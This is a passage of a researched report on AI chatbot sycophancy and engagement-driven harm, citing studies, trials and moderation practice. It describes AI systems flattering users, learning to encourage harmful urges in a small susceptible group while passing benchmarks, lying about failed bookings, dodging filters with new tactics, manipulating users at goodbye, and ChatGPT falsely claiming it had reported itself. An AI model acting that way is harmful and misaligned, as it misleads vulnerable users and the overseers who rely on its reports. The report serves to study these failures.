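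The ordinary chatbot was biased towards users, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting their leaning. But it still reduced the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the gap was about the same as for people who had used no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that talking to a sycophantic AI would push people further apart.

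Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, allow for it and still learn something from the rest of the answer. This probably works better for advice about an investment than about a quarrel, where the chatbot has only the user's account and the user's self-respect is at stake. The two studies are therefore compatible. More sycophancy made advice worse in both, but only Conlon and Schwardmann could show that mildly sycophantic advice may still be better than none.

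### Where sycophancy enters a model

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training on human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the models' scores on a test of social sycophancy, which checks, for example, whether a reply validates the user's feelings or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

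| Model | After pre-training | After training on example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came when the models learned from example answers, before any training on preferences. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase came in OLMo 3, which agreed with users' opinions 11.7 percentage points more often after a final round of training that rewarded answers a program could check and did not involve human approval.

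This result does not rule out user approval as a cause. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have inherited the habit from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. The three developers also used published datasets, not the thumbs-ups of people using a product, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of OpenAI's extra reward.

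*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used three public datasets in which people had compared replies to test whether they preferred the more agreeable one. The study counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or doubt, since agreeing with someone who is right is helpful. The last column covers only cases where the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

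| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Preferred reply was less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This is a fair summary of the totals, but the last column is less reassuring. Visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured agreement more when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter than when someone was right about a fact, where the difference was 14.2 points. Cheng and colleagues studied these moral and personal cases. Of the three groups, the visitors are the most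 like ordinary users tapping a thumbs-up. The other two groups were recruited to give ratings, and they showed little or no such preference.

Also, even when the average preference for sycophancy is weak, there can be a surplus of sycophantic replies among the highest-scoring ones, and training would amplify that surplus, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proved.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested automated judges, language models that score replies according to a written rubric. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked a model to write rubrics for 20 desirable-sounding qualities. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with these rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that favoured the opposite qualities and 37.9% for a neutral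 one. The effect is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to produce it. When they picked 20 at random, inappropriate agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Information about the user had a larger effect than the rubrics. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were adapting to the user. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The profiles and questions were synthetic, and a real chatbot's memory may be less complete, but the result supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse.

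The models also agreed more with users who signalled that they were closed to disagreement. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of these users' messages, compared with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement.

A system prompt can reduce sycophancy without retraining, as OpenAI's emergency fix was meant to do. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved support. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. A prompt telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made seven significantly more likely to withhold deserved support. About half of these new failures were severe. For example, a woman who has rightly left a violent partner needs to hear that she did the right thing,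 but a model told to put accuracy first may list the other side's arguments instead.

### Whether newer models flatter less

It is hard to say whether models are becoming more sycophantic because different tests give different answers. During training, SmolLM3 became less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected (its score fell from 66% to 43%) but more likely to agree with users' opinions (71% to 92%). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that scores also change substantially if the user asks a question instead of making a claim, and that researchers seldom check automated judges of sycophancy against what people perceive.

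In the broadest comparison over time, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including some of the leading ones in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic, but there was no significant trend after 2024.

Stanford researchers retested weaknesses that earlier papers had reported in language models, according to Gubailovsky in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user.

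The two studies may be measuring different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared only first replies, while 94% of the failures that *FIGS* recorded came later in the conversation. A model could start with a balanced answer and still yield to the user by the fifth. Both results still suggest that sycophancy has lasted longer than other known faults. One likely reason is that users are annoyed when they find an invented reference but often pleased when a model agrees with them.

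### Whether the market rewards flattery

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to curb flattery. Their participants rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones, trusted them more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return. The critical replies told participants they were in the wrong, so these results mainly show that people prefer approval to criticism. The HH test is better evidence because its testers actually came back more often.

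OpenAI's later decisions also suggest that warmth brings people back. After withdrawing HH, the company returned to its March version, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated users less, and some people complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

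By October OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality. That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Conlon and Schwardmann's study, however, found no sign of demand for more flattery. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of flattery that people like best.

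Many users notice flattery and resent it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and their comments from the second half of 2025. One person using ChatGPT to plan a start-up deliberately gave it bad ideas, and it supported them all. Others pretended to be somebody else, or asked Claude or Gemini the same question to see whether the answer would be more critical. But some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma wanted affirmation and said it helped them. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their sample can't show how many users feel either way.

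Users may be complaining about one part of a reply and giving high ratings for another. Reddit users complained about effusive openings, such as praise for a routine programming question. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the chatbot that took their side as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently did not recognise its agreement as flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattering language did. If this is right, competition will remove the effusive praise that people notice but do much less to reduce one-sided advice, which influences their decisions more.

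The April rollback fits this explanation. HH had won the A/B test, but its praise was so exaggerated that users mocked it within days. A version that agreed just as often in a more measured tone might not have been rolled back.

### Leaderboards that run on votes

Companies also compete for approval on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model to turn the votes into scores. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to make models that win votes.

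Visitors vote after one reading and seldom check the facts, which gives an advantage to replies that look thorough. In August 2024 the site's operators estimated how much of a model's success came from its style. They added measures of length and formatting to the formula. With length alone, it looks like this:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(s_a − s_b + γ(L_a − L_b))

Here s is the model's score, L is the length of its reply, and γ is the effect of length on votes, which the operators estimated from the votes themselves. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer replies and the length term comes to 0.5. The model with longer replies will win 62% of the votes. Under the original formula, this would count as higher quality, while the corrected formula gives both models the same score. Length mattered far more than headings, bold text or lists, and some small models with long, heavily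 formatted replies dropped in the corrected ranking.

A longer reply is sometimes better because it contains more, and the correction may then lower a score that the model deserved. The correction also works only for features a program can count. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, while the version it released to the public ranked far lower. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

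Agreement is harder to correct for than length, because someone has to decide whether the user was right. For training data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that developers label the claims in a set of votes as valid or not, check where voters favoured agreement, and give less weight to the cases that called for a correction. They also recommend recruiting a wider range of raters, since the annotators in Community Alignment barely favoured agreeable replies. The same labels could correct a leaderboard, but its operators would then overrule visitors about which answer was better.

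## Harm concentrated on a minority of users

Leaderboard scores and A/B test results are averages over voters or users, so they can rise while a small group of people gets much worse replies than before.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for advice. Of these, 980 prefer careful advice, while the other 20 approve of almost anything that encourages them to do what they already want, even if it is dangerous. The company could end up with any of three policies:

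| Policy | Approval among the 980 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | People given harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 60% | 20% | 59.2% | 0 |
| Indulgent with everyone | 50% | 90% | 50.8% | 1,000 |
| Careful with the 980, indulgent with the 20 | 60% | 90% | 60.6% | 20 |

Training on approval favours the last policy if the model can tell the two groups apart. An A/B test would show a gain of 1.4 percentage points over giving everyone careful advice. A reviewer who read the conversations of 100 random users would find about two harmful ones on average, with a one in eight chance of finding none.

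A better measure wouldn't solve this by itself. If an update made 980 people better off by 1 point each and 20 people worse off by 30 points each, average well-being would still rise by 0.38 points. The company would see the harm only if it could identify those 20 people and look at them separately.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) was an early controlled demonstration that a model can learn this kind of policy without anyone intending it.

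The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model answered simulated users, and a second language model generated each user's rating. Training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit.

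| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
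| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large, also developed them.

One experiment divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges. The rest were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else good advice.

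The model recognised the susceptible users from short descriptions of their backgrounds, even with no mention of gullibility. A real chatbot can get similar clues from its memory or earlier messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree more when given a profile of the user, which suggests that such clues already affect replies.

Standard tests often failed to detect the change. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark often stayed the same even when all the users had been exploitable. When only 2% had been, the scores were no different from the original model's. Benchmark questions don't come from lonely or dependent people, so they don't trigger the behaviour the model would show with such users.

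Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on the harmful replies in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model had become safer.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the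 model still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that remained.

Forbidding one tactic led the model to use another that the filter allowed. This resembles the pattern Zuckerberg described on Facebook, where posts that almost broke the rules drew the most engagement.

The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The conversations were only one or two turns long. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback like this. That is a good argument that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how quickly training would teach a commercial model to exploit it. Real ratings are sparse and noisy, and companies combine them with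 other rewards.

### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 0.076% carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

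About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Risk was also more common among users who showed signs of crisis or isolation.

In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave the risky ones a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on those ratings would therefore push a model in the direction that Williams and colleagues found. Most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it, so some of the worst-affected users may also have been among the most satisfied.

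But the study doesn't show that training on ratings caused these replies, or that Claude had learned to single anyone out. Typically, users asked for validation, got it, and built on it, and the distortion grew over the conversation. The automated judgements were also fairly rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

### When the user says goodbye

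Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, have a more direct reason to prolong conversations, since many earn money from adverts and subscriptions. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what these apps do when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies to the goodbye by hand.

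The replies were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Some of the manipulative replies made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you"), and others hinted at something the user would miss. Flourish, a well-being app, gave no manipulative replies. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps was 31%.

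The audit doesn't show why the apps behaved this way. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had published a method for training chatbots to keep people talking. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and some may have wanted a possessive one. Training on approval can also have the opposite effect: Meta's chatbot, trained on users' heart reactions, kept saying goodbye too early.

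De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. Participants then sent a goodbye message, received one of six replies, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says she needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
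| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in the story | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that these replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, partly because people barely engaged after an ordinary goodbye. The largest gain in time was about 80 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. Of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

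Eighty seconds does little harm to someone who chats once, but the people who encounter these tactics most often are likely to be those who already talk to a chatbot the most. In data from real chatbots, people said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations, compared with 12–23% of conversations overall.

Competition may not remove the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply. In another experiment, people who saw the arm-grabbing or needy reply were much more likely to say they would stop using the app, but people who saw "one more thing" were not. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that its 34 participants often missed manipulation that looked like ordinary politeness or flattery. A smaller group recognised some replies as manipulative but accepted or even preferred them, finding them comforting or entertaining.

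### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered an enormously powerful mathematical formula. The conversation lasted 300 hours, according to Nolan (2025) in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article in Fortune's Chinese edition. For about three weeks, Brooks believed that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger and that its fate depended on him. Google's Gemini eventually helped him see that none of this was true.

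Brooks gave his transcripts of more than a million words to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler (2025) writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour to OpenAI, it replied that it had flagged the conversation and that people would review it as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this.

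Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm he had suffered. The team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and later encouraged him to give bad replies a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down is a very poor way to report such an experience, because it shows only that a user disliked one message, and Brooks had spent weeks believing ChatGPT's claims.

Adler also ran some of the messages through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. According to Futurism, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming Brooks's uniqueness. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that the agreement figure comes from a sample of 200 messages. Without the same figures for ordinary conversations, it is hard to say whether ChatGPT agreed with Brooks more than it agrees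 with other users.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. It classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but the category was broad. Its most common form was a summary of what the user had said, which a good listener might also give.

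Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. They responded better to suicidal thoughts, but still encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9% of cases.

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. A company that rewarded its chatbot for longer conversations could therefore reinforce both behaviours. All 19 people in the study had reported harm, so it can't show how often similar conversations end well.

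### How many people this affects

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates the percentages of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the company's chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Platformer used that total to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

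| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs. The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

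These estimates are rough because false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they can in content moderation. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people flagged. The system must also miss some people who are ill.

The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems. OpenAI gives no rates for similar people who don't use ChatGPT, and among 800 million users, many would be ill or suicidal in any week whatever the chatbot did. But with that many users, a failure affecting one in a thousand would affect 800,000 people.

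### Approval, long conversations and illness

Some families and users have sued over such cases, but the cause is often unclear. Training on approval could have taught the chatbot to agree with people it should have contradicted. The simulated experiments and the high ratings of risky conversations support this explanation. But Brooks's episode was in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-4o with the extra thumbs-up reward. That reward therefore can't explain his case, though other training on human preferences might.

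Long conversations could make an ordinary weakness much worse. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists them among the situations where the company's safeguards can fail. A chatbot also tends to copy its own earlier turns, as Meta's characters did with emojis, so after agreeing many times it may be more likely to agree again. However, people who are becoming delusional may also talk for longer, so a long conversation could be a result of the delusion as well as a cause.

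The evidence on memory is mixed. User profiles made models agree more with users, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial in which giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference to how attached people became or how well they felt. The trial did not test whether memory reinforces delusions.

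The illness may also have come before the chatbot use. Someone with mania might talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania, and would have been ill anyway. This is less likely in Brooks's case because he had no psychiatric history, though he later feared he had an undiagnosed disorder, according to Fortune (2025).

These causes can work together. Illness or loneliness may make a person susceptible, a long conversation gives the chatbot more information about them, and training affects how it uses that information. OpenAI's results suggest that training matters even when the user is already ill. The company estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies by 65% in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. Clinicians also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.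 Better replies should help, but OpenAI hasn't shown that fewer people were harmed.

### What trials found about loneliness and dependence

Randomised trials can separate a chatbot's effects from the problems that lead people to use one. Some have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session. On most days they were also less lonely than a control group. The study shows that people felt real relief, but it doesn't establish that the relief lasts.

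*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people for three weeks while some chatted with Replika every day and others played word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

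A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI is less reassuring about heavy use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes.

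People who used ChatGPT more ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign people to heavier use, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being through less contact with people, but this is also a statistical prediction and does not prove cause.

Kirk and colleagues avoided part of this problem by controlling the chatbot's behaviour. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

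At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Over the month, the warm versions made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. The warm versions were no more helpful and had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Ratings from a first conversation, which developers often train on, would therefore overstate how much people like a warm chatbot after a month.

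Again, the average hid differences between people. About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to part from it, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of growing dependency. About one additional person developed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics. But the pattern isn't a diagnosis, and much of the sadness appeared in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

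The effect of a chatbot also depends on what other support a person has. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them over six months. Several had stopped seeing a therapist because of the cost, and others didn't want to burden their friends. Participants described comfort and help with putting feelings into words, as well as dependence and one-sided validation. For someone with no other support, an imperfect chatbot may be better than nothing, so removing it could also do harm.

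None of these trials could rule out rare but severe harm. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about five minutes a day on ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes, while Brooks spent many hours a day on it. The trials were also too small. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, only one or two of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate. That would be a very large trial for a university, but a chatbot company could run it as an ordinary A/B test if it could identify the signs reliably.

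## Moderating what a chatbot says in private

To identify signs of harm reliably, a company has to decide which conversations to check, what to look for and what to do when it finds something. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe several layers of checks, some of which run before a reply appears and others days later.

A man who tells a chatbot that his former boss is going to pay for what he did may be preparing a claim for unpaid wages, venting, or planning to hurt someone.

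### From trained rules to age checks

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers write a policy, turn it into example answers and safety scores, and train the model on them. When the man writes his message, the model processes it with the system prompt and the conversation so far, then produces an answer, a partial answer, a refusal or a suggestion to get help. A good reply would probably ask him what he means. Models are less dependable in long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

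Separate classifiers check the user's messages and the model's replies. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The company's software uses a classifier's score to let the exchange continue, block it or send it to another model. OpenAI sends messages that show acute distress to models that reason for longer before they answer. Classifiers can miss a meaning that depends on context. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* gives an example from Instagram, where a juice-box emoji stood for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Classifiers can also cause acceptable messages to be blocked. The man's remark might get a high score even if he only wants his wages.

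Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across conversations, since one remark may mean little by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from different chats. OpenAI has also trained the model to be more cautious with users whom its systems flag as potentially high risk. Users may also receive a warning or lose their accounts, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. The man's remark would be more worrying if he had asked for his boss's home address the day before. But a crime novelist could also build up an alarming record, and might never learn why the chatbot had become guarded.

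Some flagged conversations then go to a human reviewer, who can dismiss the flag, penalise the account or pass the case on. Users can appeal against a penalty by email or through customer support. As on Facebook, reviewers see only what the software flags, and most of those flags may be false alarms. Reviewers also have only the text to judge by, and when they read the exchange the next day they usually can't ask the man what he meant, as the chatbot could have.

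If someone seems to be in danger, the next step is a crisis referral, usually to a helpline, a friend or a professional. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on these referrals for its October 2025 update, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It has also worked on recognising less obvious risks such as sleep deprivation, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. A referral can fail because the advice is out of date or puts the user off. Anthropic has to use its system prompt to steer people with eating disorders away from a helpline that no longer exists. Its testers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help while directing them to it. For threats against other people, the referral may go to the police.

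Age checks determine which rules apply. Anthropic allows only adults to use its Claude app, while OpenAI has stricter rules for anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18. For these users, ChatGPT should not engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If OpenAI predicts a user's age wrongly, an adult may get the rules for minors or a minor may get the rules for adults. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six of OpenAI's tests for teenage users, but OpenAI ran those tests with the teenage protections switched on. The tests therefore measure how the model treats users already identified as teenagers, not how often OpenAI identifies them correctly.

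### What changes without an audience

| | Social platform | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | Users | The company's model |
| How the company corrects a fault | Acts on individual posts or changes the ranking | Changes the model or its instructions |
| What the company can see | Posts and people's reactions to them | Every message on both sides |
| Who can report a bad item | Anyone who sees it | Usually only the user who received it |
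| What outsiders can see | Public posts | Only what users share |
| Where harm appears | Often in a single post | Sometimes only over many messages |

A chatbot company has the advantage of controlling the source of the content it moderates. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely solved the problem by updating the Claude app's system prompt.

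Anthropic tested the next version, Fable 5.1, in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, with another Claude model playing the user. It behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations without a system prompt and in 94% with the app's system prompt. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The prompt did not help in long conversations about elections, where the rate was 90% without it and 88% with it.

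A change to the app also doesn't reach everyone who uses the model. Other companies build products on Claude with their own system prompts, and Anthropic can only encourage them to add similar protections. Central control can spread a fault quickly, as it did with the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025.

Faults are much harder to find in private chats because there is no audience. Many people may see a false post on Facebook, and any of them can report it, but a chatbot's flattering reply reaches one person, who may well be pleased with it. Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI only after his delusion had ended. Micah Carroll, one of the researchers who trained chatbots on simulated users, has said that only the companies could detect harmful conversations with a small fraction of users. Slashdot's *Harmful Responses Observed from LLMs Optimized for Human Feedback* quotes him from the Washington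 Post.

Users sometimes make faults public themselves, as they did with the April 2025 update. They are much more likely to do so when many of them see a fault and find it ridiculous than when it affects a few people who are grateful for it.

### Why a content filter misses flattery

A content filter checks for things such as threats, sexual material involving children, or instructions for making a weapon. Suppose a woman complains to a chatbot about her sister every evening for a month, and each time it replies that her sister sounds exhausting. By the end of the month, she has stopped answering her sister's calls. The filter would pass all thirty replies because none breaks a rule. A human reviewer who saw only one of them would probably pass it too, since a good friend might have said the same.

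Making the filter stricter wouldn't solve this. "You were right to leave" is good support for someone who has left a violent partner but poor advice for someone who has walked out over a forgotten birthday. The chatbot has only the user's account of what happened, so a filter that blocked the sentence in the second case would often block it in the first. Prompts that put accuracy first had the same drawback in the *FIGS* tests.

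Anthropic reports on sycophancy in its alignment assessments, which examine a model's general tendencies, separately from its tests of harmful requests. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore no evidence that a chatbot gives honest advice. In the June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had markedly decreased, but noted some "wet blanket" replies. Training is better suited to reducing sycophancy than a filter that can only block replies, because it can change the balance of every reply.

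OpenAI has begun to test for danger that appears only over a whole conversation. In its hardest tests on self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from context. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on these tests. But these tests cover harmful intentions in the user, and the woman with the sister has none, since the harm in her case comes from the chatbot's replies.

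To detect it, a person or another model would have to read the whole month of conversations together and judge how her beliefs had changed. Sharma and colleagues showed that language models can make rough judgements of this kind about single conversations. Doing this for each user over months would be harder, partly because a person can also have good reasons for falling out with a sister.

### Measuring both kinds of error

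Anthropic publishes the rates of both unsafe answers and false refusals. Its single-message tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, using one set of harmful requests and one set of acceptable requests on the same sensitive subjects. The table shows the results with no system prompt and with the Claude app's system prompt.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no prompt | Unsafe answers, Claude app | False refusals, no prompt | False refusals, Claude app |
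|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
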